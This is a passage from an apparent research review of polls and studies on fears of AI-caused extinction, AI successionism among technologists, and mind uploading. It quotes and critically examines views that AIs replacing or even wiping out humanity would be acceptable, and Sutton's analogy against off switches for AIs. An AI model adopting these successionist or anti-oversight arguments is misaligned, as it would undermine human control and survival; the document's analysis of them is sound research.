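| YouGov, November 2023 | The same | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least "moderate" |
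| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The rise from 46% in YouGov's poll to 73% in Quinnipiac University's poll three and a half years later doesn't show that worry grew, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about worry that AI *will end* the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about worry that future systems could potentially *threaten* human survival. Something can threaten our survival without ending it, as nuclear weapons have done for decades, so more people will worry about a threat than about extinction, even if nobody changes their mind between the polls.

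The share of undecided respondents also differs, though this matters less. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, while 11% were unsure when YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November. Leaving out the undecided would raise YouGov's November figure from 43% to 48%, still far below 73%.

The Politico poll measured likelihood, so it shouldn't be grouped with the other two. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Most of the people the headline counts as terrified gave answers between these two. A "moderate" chance might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, and neither is necessarily terrified. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, also reports an estimate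 of likelihood as fear. Far fewer voters, 27%, called extinction from AI *likely* in The Argument's June poll.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll that found most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is even further from the question of extinction, because harming people includes acts that humanity would easily survive, such as shutting down a hospital.

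### How the question changes the answer

YouGov checked whether two earlier questions in its first poll had made people more worried about AI ending the human race. One asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In a second poll that April, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov dropped the first question and moved the second to the end. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, and 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned, so the earlier questions don't seem to have affected the original figure.

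Naming a cause seems to raise concern. In the second poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. Yet anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. YouGov describes this as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed possibility to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The same may have happened in March 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so that 41% should include everyone who was worried about AI.

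People can also be concerned about many things at once. In April 2023, AI came fifth out of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Concern on this scale can be very mild. In August 2025, respondents could select no more than three causes as the most likely (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war still led with 55%, but climate change fell to 34% and pandemics to 26%. The limit of three answers must explain much of that fall, though part of it may be a real change in opinion, since COVID-19 was a fresher memory in 2023.

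The timing of a poll also matters. In its first April poll, YouGov quoted an open letter by technology leaders and found that 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause in some AI development. Days later, 61% supported a pause when asked the same question. The second poll also randomly assigned people to other versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments and 60% when it gave arguments from both sides. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. The fall from 69% to 61% is harder to attribute to chance. The letter was very recent news during the first poll, and the two polls asked their questions in different orders.

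The September 2026 polls also came just after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and after its chief executive called for a slowdown. Concern may therefore have been unusually high that month and could fall again.

### Has worry risen?

Some of the increase is probably real. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that worry has risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals and has barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). If about a quarter of Americans are liberal, the change among liberals alone would add about five points to the national figure.

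These figures also show that a national rise from 46% to 73% on YouGov's question is practically impossible. Even if every American who is neither liberal nor conservative were now concerned, the total would be only about 71%. Much of the gap between YouGov's first poll and Quinnipiac's must therefore come from differences between the polls.

Comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys cover only one point in time, according to Our World in Data. One of the better series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which repeats a question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Concern has increased over the years, but this may not mean that people are more worried about extinction, since they could instead be more worried about losing their jobs to AI.

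### Distrust of the companies

People who reject an AI-run future may be rejecting the companies that would build it. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. Most (71%) also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and more people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

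If people object mainly because they distrust the companies, they might accept AI rule under different ownership. In the earlier Blue Rose poll on work, the most popular arrangement was for every citizen to own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. Pollsters could test this by describing the same AI-run future to everyone and randomly varying whether a company, a government or all citizens own the AI. If the share who objected stayed near two thirds in every version, distrust of the companies couldn't be the main explanation.

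People may also doubt that the future would go as well as the question implies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% of the voters in Bryson Gillette's September survey expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. People who expect this may not believe it when they are told that an AI-run future is a success, just as many participants in the experiments on digital minds didn't believe it when they were told that digital humans can suffer.

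### Control, survival and the welfare of AIs

Rejecting AI rule is different from putting human survival first. Suppose an AI government would keep humanity safe from nuclear war and pandemics, while a human government would leave a 10% chance of extinction this century. Someone who puts survival first should choose the AI, but someone who cares more about self-government might accept the risk, as people sometimes risk their lives for their country's independence. Blue Rose's respondents could be of either kind, because a person who hates the idea of machine rule may also assume human rule is safer.

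Their answers are also compatible with impartial value. An impartial person could reject an AI-run future because billions of humans would lead less meaningful lives in it. The Blue Rose and Bryson Gillette results don't cover how well the AIs' lives would go, so they can't show whether people would accept such a loss if the AIs gained enough.

Without that information, most respondents probably picture machines that feel nothing. Clearer Thinking found that, of 16 concerns about AI, people worried least about AI suffering, and suggests that many people find AI consciousness implausible or give AIs no moral weight. Opposition to legal rights for AI (72% in the Blue Rose poll) is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat an AI they believed could suffer. In the AIMS survey, support for legal rights was higher when the statement specified sentient AIs, but still well short of a majority.

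The word "rights" may also put people off, because it suggests voting or owning property. A person can want the law to forbid torturing a sentient AI without wanting the AI to vote. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* asks how far the legal system should protect the welfare of different groups, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than asking a yes-or-no question about rights.

### Sharing decisions with AI

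None of these polls found a majority for putting AI in charge, but large majorities would let it take part in decisions. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people to imagine that AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. 3% wanted to rely on AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a lack of trust in AI. Wanting both could also be sensible, since a human might catch some of the AI's mistakes even if the AI makes fewer overall.

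People also want to be able to take power back from AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An AI with such a switch could still make most everyday decisions, but humans would keep final authority.

These preferences may not prevent a gradual handover to AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of American adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the latest survey, even though people still preferred humans to make consequential decisions. Someone might accept AI advice on a medical scan, then on a loan and later on a court sentence, without ever considering the question Blue Rose asked about a world run by AI. A poll that presented such steps one at a time could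 show at which step people would object.

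## What AI researchers and technologists say about being replaced

Several well-known technologists have said they would accept AI replacing humanity, in some cases even if humans died out. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree, because no one seems to have surveyed a clearly defined group of AI researchers on whether they would approve of it. Most of the evidence is statements by individuals.

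Some of this testimony is more reliable than the rest. When a named person makes a public statement, others can check the wording and ask what it meant. A journalist's quotation from an unnamed researcher is harder to check, though people may speak more freely anonymously. Informal estimates of how many researchers hold a view depend on whom the estimator happens to have met.

### Public statements

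The clearest statement about being replaced comes from Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, in March 2025. Later that year, the writer David A. Price asked him for a Wall Street Journal essay whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton said. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the essay.

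Sutton's answer is conditional, and Sutton didn't claim that the condition holds. But the question was about AIs killing everyone, so the answer covers much more than a peaceful handover. Sutton also compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison supports giving AIs freedom, but it is a weak argument for accepting extinction, because parents who would never want such a button still don't expect their children to kill them.

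Landymore covered the same essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The headline is misleading, because Sutton spoke openly and described an outcome he could accept, not one he hoped for.

The evidence about Google co-founder Larry Page's views is second-hand. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled that at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Musk and Tegmark both worry about AI, and they may remember Page's side of the argument as more extreme than it was.

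Musk's position may have shifted since then. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him describing superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Teslo takes the remark as a sign that Musk has come to accept AI succeeding humanity, though he may have been joking.

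Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) presents several powerful people as supporters of the movement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers as "patron saints", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Their remarks are poor evidence that they support successionism, because someone can want faster progress without wanting AI to take over. Andreessen declares in his manifesto, as quoted in the LessWrong essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, that humans will always be the masters of technology.

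However, Altman has also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). According to the newsletter *AI #14*, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories publicly supported preventing extinction, but they could still accept a future in which AIs rule and humans live on.

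More recent warnings from inside the industry are stronger. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Someone can estimate a high risk of extinction without approving of it. Hubinger also said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that he wants to prevent that outcome.

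### What people say off the record

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox on the condition of naming only the keynote speakers. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy.

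Faggella argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine "on the cosmic level" if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

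The guests didn't all agree. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. Some hoped to keep an improved version of humanity, and not everyone accepted the label "AI successionist". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

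Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. The symposium shows that some people at leading companies hold it, but can't be used to estimate how many, because the organiser chose whom to invite and people who find the idea repugnant had little reason to come. Those companies may not share the view.

Teslo has also heard people in San Francisco say that they could accept human extinction as long as a better successor followed. She doesn't think this position is common, and says most people there want humanity to survive, but many of them expect humans to hand control to a benevolent AI. One person who builds AI at a large company told her that this was "not my preferred outcome" but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists, and that it was much better than everyone dying. If researchers asked him in a survey whether AI rule was "acceptable", they might count him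 as a successionist, even though he would accept it only as unavoidable.

### The claim that 5% to 10% of developers would accept replacement

People in online discussions sometimes say that 5% to 10% of AI developers would accept AI replacing humanity. This figure doesn't seem to come from a survey. The nearest first-hand source is *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Others were already using the 5% to 10% figure before Critch published his estimate, so it may have a different origin, or several people may have made similar guesses.

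Critch based the estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom said that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. These colleagues weren't a random sample, and Critch didn't describe keeping a count or asking everyone the same question. Critch has worked on the dangers of AI since 2012, so people with strong opinions about extinction may have been especially likely to bring them up. Others may have kept quiet because they knew Critch would object. The number of conversations would have been enough with a random sample. If 30 of 300 randomly chosen developers had accepted extinction, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points.

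The estimate also covers more than successionism in the usual sense. Critch lists six attitudes that can lead people to accept extinction:

- caring only about one's own goals or group
- fixating on short-term goals
- thinking humanity is evil
- being willing to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future
- being in love with an AI
- seeing AIs as humanity's children

A developer who only wants to get rich may be willing to risk extinction without thinking that AIs would be worthy successors. Counting only people who welcome AI as a successor would therefore give a lower figure.

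About 7% of the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues said that human extinction within a century would be good, which is within Critch's range for AI developers. So Critch's estimate, even if it is right, doesn't show that developers are unusual. Being okay with *causing* extinction is a more extreme attitude than thinking it would be good, so developers might still be much more accepting than the public, but showing that would require asking both groups the same question.

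Other insiders describe how common this view is without giving numbers. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that researchers often talk at dinners and parties about a "mind virus" that makes people favour humans over AI. He said few people believe this, but they hold positions of great influence. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an academic paper that calls a similar sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers. These descriptions could both be accurate, since 5% of researchers, for example, could seem few to one person and alarmingly many to another.

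It is also unclear how much a small minority could do. Critch, who strongly opposes successionism, puts the chance of humanity surviving AI at about 15%, partly because some people will willingly let machines take over the economy. A reader of Critch's LessWrong post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, objected that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The reader thought it would be harder to get them to agree that extinction is coming and on how to prevent it.

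### What surveys of AI researchers measure

In the largest international survey of AI researchers, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on the 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand.

| Worry | Share of answers |
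|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly not concerned about extinction. That doesn't follow, because the question asked about people's *biggest* worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 95% chance that it will spread misinformation could reasonably answer "misinformation".

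The answers are even weaker evidence about approval. Someone who looks forward to AI succession wouldn't list it as a worry and might complain about slow progress instead, but someone who wants AI to cure cancer might make the same complaint. The few who said that nothing worries them could also be successionists, though the example Karanam gives has a more ordinary explanation: "Nothing, it's just a software."

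AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes a survey in which researchers divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of advanced AI, ranging from "extremely good" (such as rapidly growing human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). The median researcher gave the worst outcome 5%.

This question would be hard to answer for a successionist who expects AIs to replace humanity and thinks that would be wonderful. They could put the probability under "extremely good", which is their honest judgment, or under "extremely bad", because that category mentions extinction. The two answers would look like opposite forecasts despite reflecting the same beliefs. With only a few successionists in the sample, the median would barely move, so the survey may measure expectations well enough without showing who would welcome extinction.

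For one survey, AI Impacts recruited from a defined list, inviting 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 17% responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that a later AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers may have been biased towards alarm. People who worry about extinction might be keener to take part in such surveys. But AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* reports that the group's invitation mentioned progress in the field and payment, so people found out about the extinction question only after they had started.

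Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the welfare of conscious AI, a topic closer to the values behind successionism. But a researcher can want to protect conscious AIs and still want humans to survive, just as someone can who wants to protect animals.

### A survey that would measure approval

A survey of how common successionism is would need to describe the specific future it asks about. "Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?" could refer to AIs making the decisions while humans live comfortably, to humans choosing to have no more children, or to a massacre. *Varieties of doom* similarly argues that answering the popular question of how likely "doom" is with a single number mixes outcomes that differ morally.

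A better question might be: "Suppose that over the next 200 years, people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left. Conscious AIs carry on civilisation, and their lives are at least as good as human lives are now. Compared with a future in which humans also survive, would this be better, worse or about equally good?" Other versions could describe a future in which the AIs kill people, or one in which nobody knows whether the AIs are conscious. Researchers could ask separately whether respondents expect such a future, whether they would help to bring it about and whether they see any way to stop it.

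Whoever runs the survey would also have to account for people who don't respond. If 5% of AI researchers were successionists and they were twice as likely as others to respond, they would make up almost 10% of the respondents. It would help to describe the survey neutrally in the invitation, as AI Impacts did. It would also help to sample employees of the leading companies separately, because they may think differently from academics who publish at conferences.

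Some respondents might hide an unpopular view even in an anonymous survey. Researchers often address this with a list experiment, in which half of the respondents see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with, and the difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. This method loses a lot of information, so with 2,000 respondents the margin of error would typically be around 9 percentage points, compared with about one point for a direct question. A 9-point margin is too large to tell 5% from zero, so an anonymous direct question is probably the better choice for a view this rare.

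### Why some technologists accept succession

One explanation is that they reasoned impartially and accepted the conclusion. If AIs could be far happier and more numerous than humans, a future without us might contain much more value from an impartial standpoint. Faggella's torch argument has this form.

But impartial reasoning also gives grounds for caution. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander says he would want AI successors to be conscious, to exist as distinct individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy. He doubts that such AIs will appear by default. If the AIs that replaced humanity felt nothing, the future could have no value.

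Even if the AIs met these conditions, Alexander would still object to them taking over by force. He expects that even Page would want humans to fight back if technologically superior aliens came to kill us and take Earth's resources. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force. An impartial person can share that preference, since the deaths in a violent takeover would count too.

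Some of the reasons that successionists give aren't impartial. The researcher at the symposium took comfort in AIs having learned from human text, but an impartial judge wouldn't care whose text it was. Sutton calls AIs our children, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did decades ago, and this isn't impartial either, because people favour their own children for being theirs. These technologists may have the ordinary wish for their descendants to inherit the world, but count AIs as their descendants.

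Researchers' views may also partly reflect who enters and stays in the field. People who see the mind as a kind of computation, or value intelligence above almost everything else, may be more likely to become AI researchers. Those who come to fear the technology may leave, as Coxon did. A study that followed students from before they chose a career could separate these effects from the influence of the work itself.

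*The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes that building AI creates a need for successionist beliefs. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. This tension is uncomfortable, as is the prospect of becoming obsolete. Successionism relieves both discomforts by presenting a possible catastrophe as progress and the people building AI as heroes. On this view, the idea spreads because it makes people feel better, whether or not it's true. The essay predicts that the pressure to believe it will be strongest among people close to AI development and will grow as more powerful AI approaches.

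This is plausible, but it can explain too much. The essay accepts that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension, and that people more often tell themselves the risk is low or it's better for the good guys to build AI first. If almost any comforting belief fits the hypothesis, finding a few successionists doesn't confirm it. Hubinger works at a leading company, gives a high estimate of the risk and still treats extinction as a disaster, so the discomfort doesn't push everyone towards accepting extinction. Moravec's talk of "mind children" also long predates the current race to build superintelligence.

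A stronger test would compare researchers who give the same estimate of extinction risk but do different work. If those who make AI more powerful were more accepting of succession than those who study its safety, that would give the hypothesis some support. But people who already accept succession could be more likely to choose that work, so the study would need to survey people before and after they changed jobs. Even a convincing result wouldn't settle whether successionists are right, because a belief can be true even if people hold it for comfort.

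Social status may also affect what people are willing to say. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview with an observer of Silicon Valley, writes that "doomer" is the lowest-status label there and that provocative plans to automate everything win admiration. Cheerfully accepting extinction could therefore be partly bravado. Samuel says in an interview on the podcast The Gray Area that successionism borrows old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. These explanations could each apply to different people, or all to the same person.

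### Does the label hide a wider view?

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term makes a widespread wish to replace humanity look like a fringe one. Successionists want new, autonomous AIs to replace us. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but hope to become "posthuman" themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres considers both groups "pro-extinctionist" because, in Torres's view, ordinary humans would die out either way.

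Torres gives the example of Altman, who doesn't appear to be a successionist but has argued that humans must merge with machines to survive. Altman also signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that someone can digitise it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but warned that they carry risks.

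The point about terminology is good, because a survey that asked only about AIs would miss people who want altered humans to take over. However, the Vox article that Torres criticises describes both groups at the symposium. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Torres.

The step from wanting posthumans to wanting extinction is more doubtful. Torres acknowledges that someone could want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, but thinks this is unlikely to happen because posthumans would see us as useless and want our resources. That may be right. But if people disagree with this prediction or haven't thought about it, the fact that their plans might lead to human extinction doesn't mean they want it. Torres acknowledges that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should end, and nothing Torres quotes from him shows that he privately thinks so.

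## Studies of mind uploading and human enhancement

In a survey of 1,007 English speakers, people on average slightly approved of a scientist who moved his mind into a computer and lost his body. But in American experiments, people thought an exact digital copy of a human brain would feel only about as much as an ant does.

Mind uploading means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the copy thinks as the person did. Torres thinks the wish to upload our minds could lead to human extinction just as surely as the wish for AI successors. Whether other people would call this outcome extinction depends on whether they think an uploaded mind is human, whether it is the same person as before, and whether that person has survived and still has experiences.

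Someone can accept one of these judgments and reject another. Suppose Anna uploads her mind and her body dies. One friend might say the program is Anna, though no longer human, because it remembers her childhood and loves her children. Another might say it has a human mind but is only a copy, and that Anna is dead. A third might think the program feels nothing. If all of humanity uploaded, the first friend would think humanity had changed its form, the second that copies had replaced everyone, and the third that nobody was left.

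### The scientist who uploads himself

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 people in all. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. Then the machines shut down, his body falls limp to the ground, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a scale from 1 to 7.

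The researchers had no theory to test at first, so they measured many traits and looked for ones that predicted approval. Three traits stood out. People with strong purity concerns, who think chastity and decency matter morally, were less approving. People high in sexual disgust, who are disgusted by things like overhearing strangers having sex, were also less approving. People with a strong interest in science fiction were more approving. The table shows how many points approval changed for each additional point on a trait, after accounting for the other traits in the model.

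| Sample | Purity concerns | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | −0.25 | not reported | +0.10 |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | −0.27 | not tested | +0.24 |
| 221 visitors to the same library | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| 303 Finnish students online | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

In the library samples, two otherwise similar people at opposite ends of the purity scale would differ in approval by about 1.6 points. Among the students, the difference would be about half as large. The traits in these models explained about a third of the variation in approval in the library samples but only 9% among the students.

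Testing so many traits at once makes false positives more likely, and the researchers dismissed several links that didn't reappear in later samples. The links with purity and science fiction appeared in all four samples. Religious Americans were less approving even after accounting for purity concerns, but religious Finns were not. It isn't clear that science fiction makes people more accepting of uploading, since people who already like the idea may read more of it.

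Few participants seem to have found uploading disgusting. When asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, they gave average ratings between 2.7 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. The studies show which people disapprove of uploading, but they don't show that disgust causes the disapproval.

### Dark traits and the afterlife

Some AI safety researchers worry that callous people might be the first to upload themselves and then use their new abilities to dominate everyone else. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested whether such people approve of uploading, using nearly the same story and 1,007 participants from Prolific. Approval had the following correlations with other traits:

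- Sexual disgust: −0.32
- Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several: 0.26
- Machiavellianism: 0.18
- Psychopathy: 0.15
- Pathogen disgust (disgust at sources of infection): −0.08
- Narcissism: −0.01

The team had preregistered a prediction about psychopathy, but its link with approval disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. In an unplanned analysis, they then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism and found a clear link. However, the two traits' correlations with approval are so similar that the difference could easily be due to chance. Machiavellianism alone predicts only about 3% of the variation in approval. Approving of a scientist's experiment is also different from wanting to upload oneself, let alone wanting power over others.

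The link with sexual disgust is stronger and has appeared in three samples, all collected by the same research group. Laakasuo told PsyPost that the team had repeated the result "over and over again" without understanding it. A habit of giving high ratings can't explain it, because the questions about pathogen disgust used the same scale and barely predicted approval. Political conservatism doesn't explain it either.

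*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) analysed further answers from the same 1,007 people, so it isn't an independent replication. Approval of mind uploading was highest among people who believed that death is the end.

| Belief about life after death | Participants | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No afterlife | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
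| Some form of afterlife | 340 | 3.91 |

The gap between the first and last groups is just under half a standard deviation. Even the believers were close to the midpoint, so they didn't condemn uploading strongly on average.

Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that some believers may think uploading is wrong because only God should decide when a life ends, or because they see it as suicide. A believer may not need to live on in a computer, but that doesn't explain the moral objection. As the researchers point out, most people don't need glasses and don't condemn those who wear them.

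### The fate of the original body

The story doesn't say whether the scientist's body dies when it falls to the ground. In one of their 2018 studies, Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether this affects approval. Half of the participants read that his brain activity stopped but his heart kept beating, and the other half read that both stopped. Approval did not clearly differ between the two groups. With 221 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not one larger than about 0.4 standard deviations.

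This doesn't show that people are indifferent to the death of the original scientist, because his brain stopped working in both versions. None of the studies included a version in which he survives unharmed and a copy of him wakes up in the computer. The researchers deliberately avoided this because two people would then have a claim to be the scientist. But if approval were much higher when the original survived, we would know that many people had been objecting to a death.

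In 2018 the researchers concluded that people probably don't see uploading as dying. One reason was that participants who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, which suggests they saw it as a way to live longer. But that link became too weak to be sure of when the researchers accounted for sexual disgust and moral views.

The other reason was that people who condemn suicide also approved more of uploading, but this result may be reversed. According to the paper's description, high scores on the suicide scale went to people who *accept* suicide and agreed with statements such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". If that description is correct, people who accept suicide were more accepting of uploading, as we would expect if some participants did see it as suicide. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the story may partly measure attitudes to suicide.

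The researchers also varied whether the scientist's mind moved to a computer, an android body, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. About 40 people read each version. Approval didn't clearly differ between versions, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the result holds up, people object more because the mind leaves its body than because the person becomes a machine.

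### Whether a copied brain would feel anything

In the story, the scientist wakes up, but participants may not have believed it. People deny consciousness "even in perfect whole-brain emulations", according to the summary of *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast episode. The remark is based on *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, by Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola, which reports five experiments with 3,455 participants in total.

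In the main experiment, more than 1,000 Americans imagined working in 2100 with a colleague called Emma, who seems warm and friendly on a video call but turns out to be an AI. Participants rated from 0 to 100 to what extent Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings. On PRISM's podcast, Caviola recalled that humans scored close to 100, chimpanzees slightly less, ants around 45 and ChatGPT around 10.

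The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions. The second through fifth versions each added something to the previous one, and the sixth replaced Emma's origin with a human past.

| What participants read about Emma | Average rating of her feelings |
|---|---|
| She behaves exactly like a human | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts also agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and an ant |
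| You also form a strong bond with her over a year | Below an ant |
| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Slightly below an ant |
| She also has a lifelike robot body | About the same as an ant |
| She was a human friend until chips replaced her neurons one by one | Above an ant, but closer to an ant than to a chimpanzee |

"Deny" is too strong a word for these results, because participants disagreed widely about the more advanced versions, with many giving very low ratings and many others very high ones. An average of around 45 could come from half of them answering close to 0 and half close to 90. The average is still strikingly low, given that those who read about the copied brain had also read that every expert considered Emma conscious.

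The result fits with Americans' low ratings of digital humans' capacity to suffer. PRISM's summary attributes these ratings to "biological chauvinism", but they don't show that prejudice is the cause. A person may think that simulating a brain doesn't produce feelings, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce real rain.

Specialists are much less doubtful than the public about AI consciousness. On the podcast, Caviola said that only about 23% of ordinary people think it is possible in principle. In a separate survey, 67 experts gave a median probability of 90% that computers could in principle be conscious, and they thought simulated brains more likely to be conscious than systems built by machine learning. This estimate may be high partly because many of the experts study digital minds, and people who think such minds are impossible are less likely to choose that career.

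These doubts make approval of uploading harder to interpret. Someone who thinks the uploaded program feels nothing may condemn the scientist for ending his life, or may approve because he harmed only himself. Laakasuo and colleagues found in 2018 that describing the scientist's feelings after the upload didn't change approval. Participants may have assumed he was alive and conscious without being told, or they may have disbelieved the description. Asking them whether he survived would have shown which.

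### The same person or only a copy

Even people who think an upload is conscious may doubt that it is the same person. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people think losing moral traits changes who someone is more than losing memories or other mental abilities does. By this standard, there would be good reason to consider an upload the same person if it stayed as kind or as cruel as before.

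Critics objected that "she's not the same person" may only mean that someone has changed a lot. To test this, other researchers used a thought experiment in which two patients switch bodies and one of them loses their morality or their memories. Participants then had to decide, for example, which patient must die. Continuity of moral character still affected their choices, which suggests that they were judging something like identity and not only similarity.

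Memory seems to matter more when people decide who should inherit. In experiments with 1,525 people, participants considered a hypothetical accident that split one person into two, and decided who should get the original person's compensation money or inheritance. Most relied mainly on memories, personality and other psychological traits, and gave some weight to the body and social relationships.

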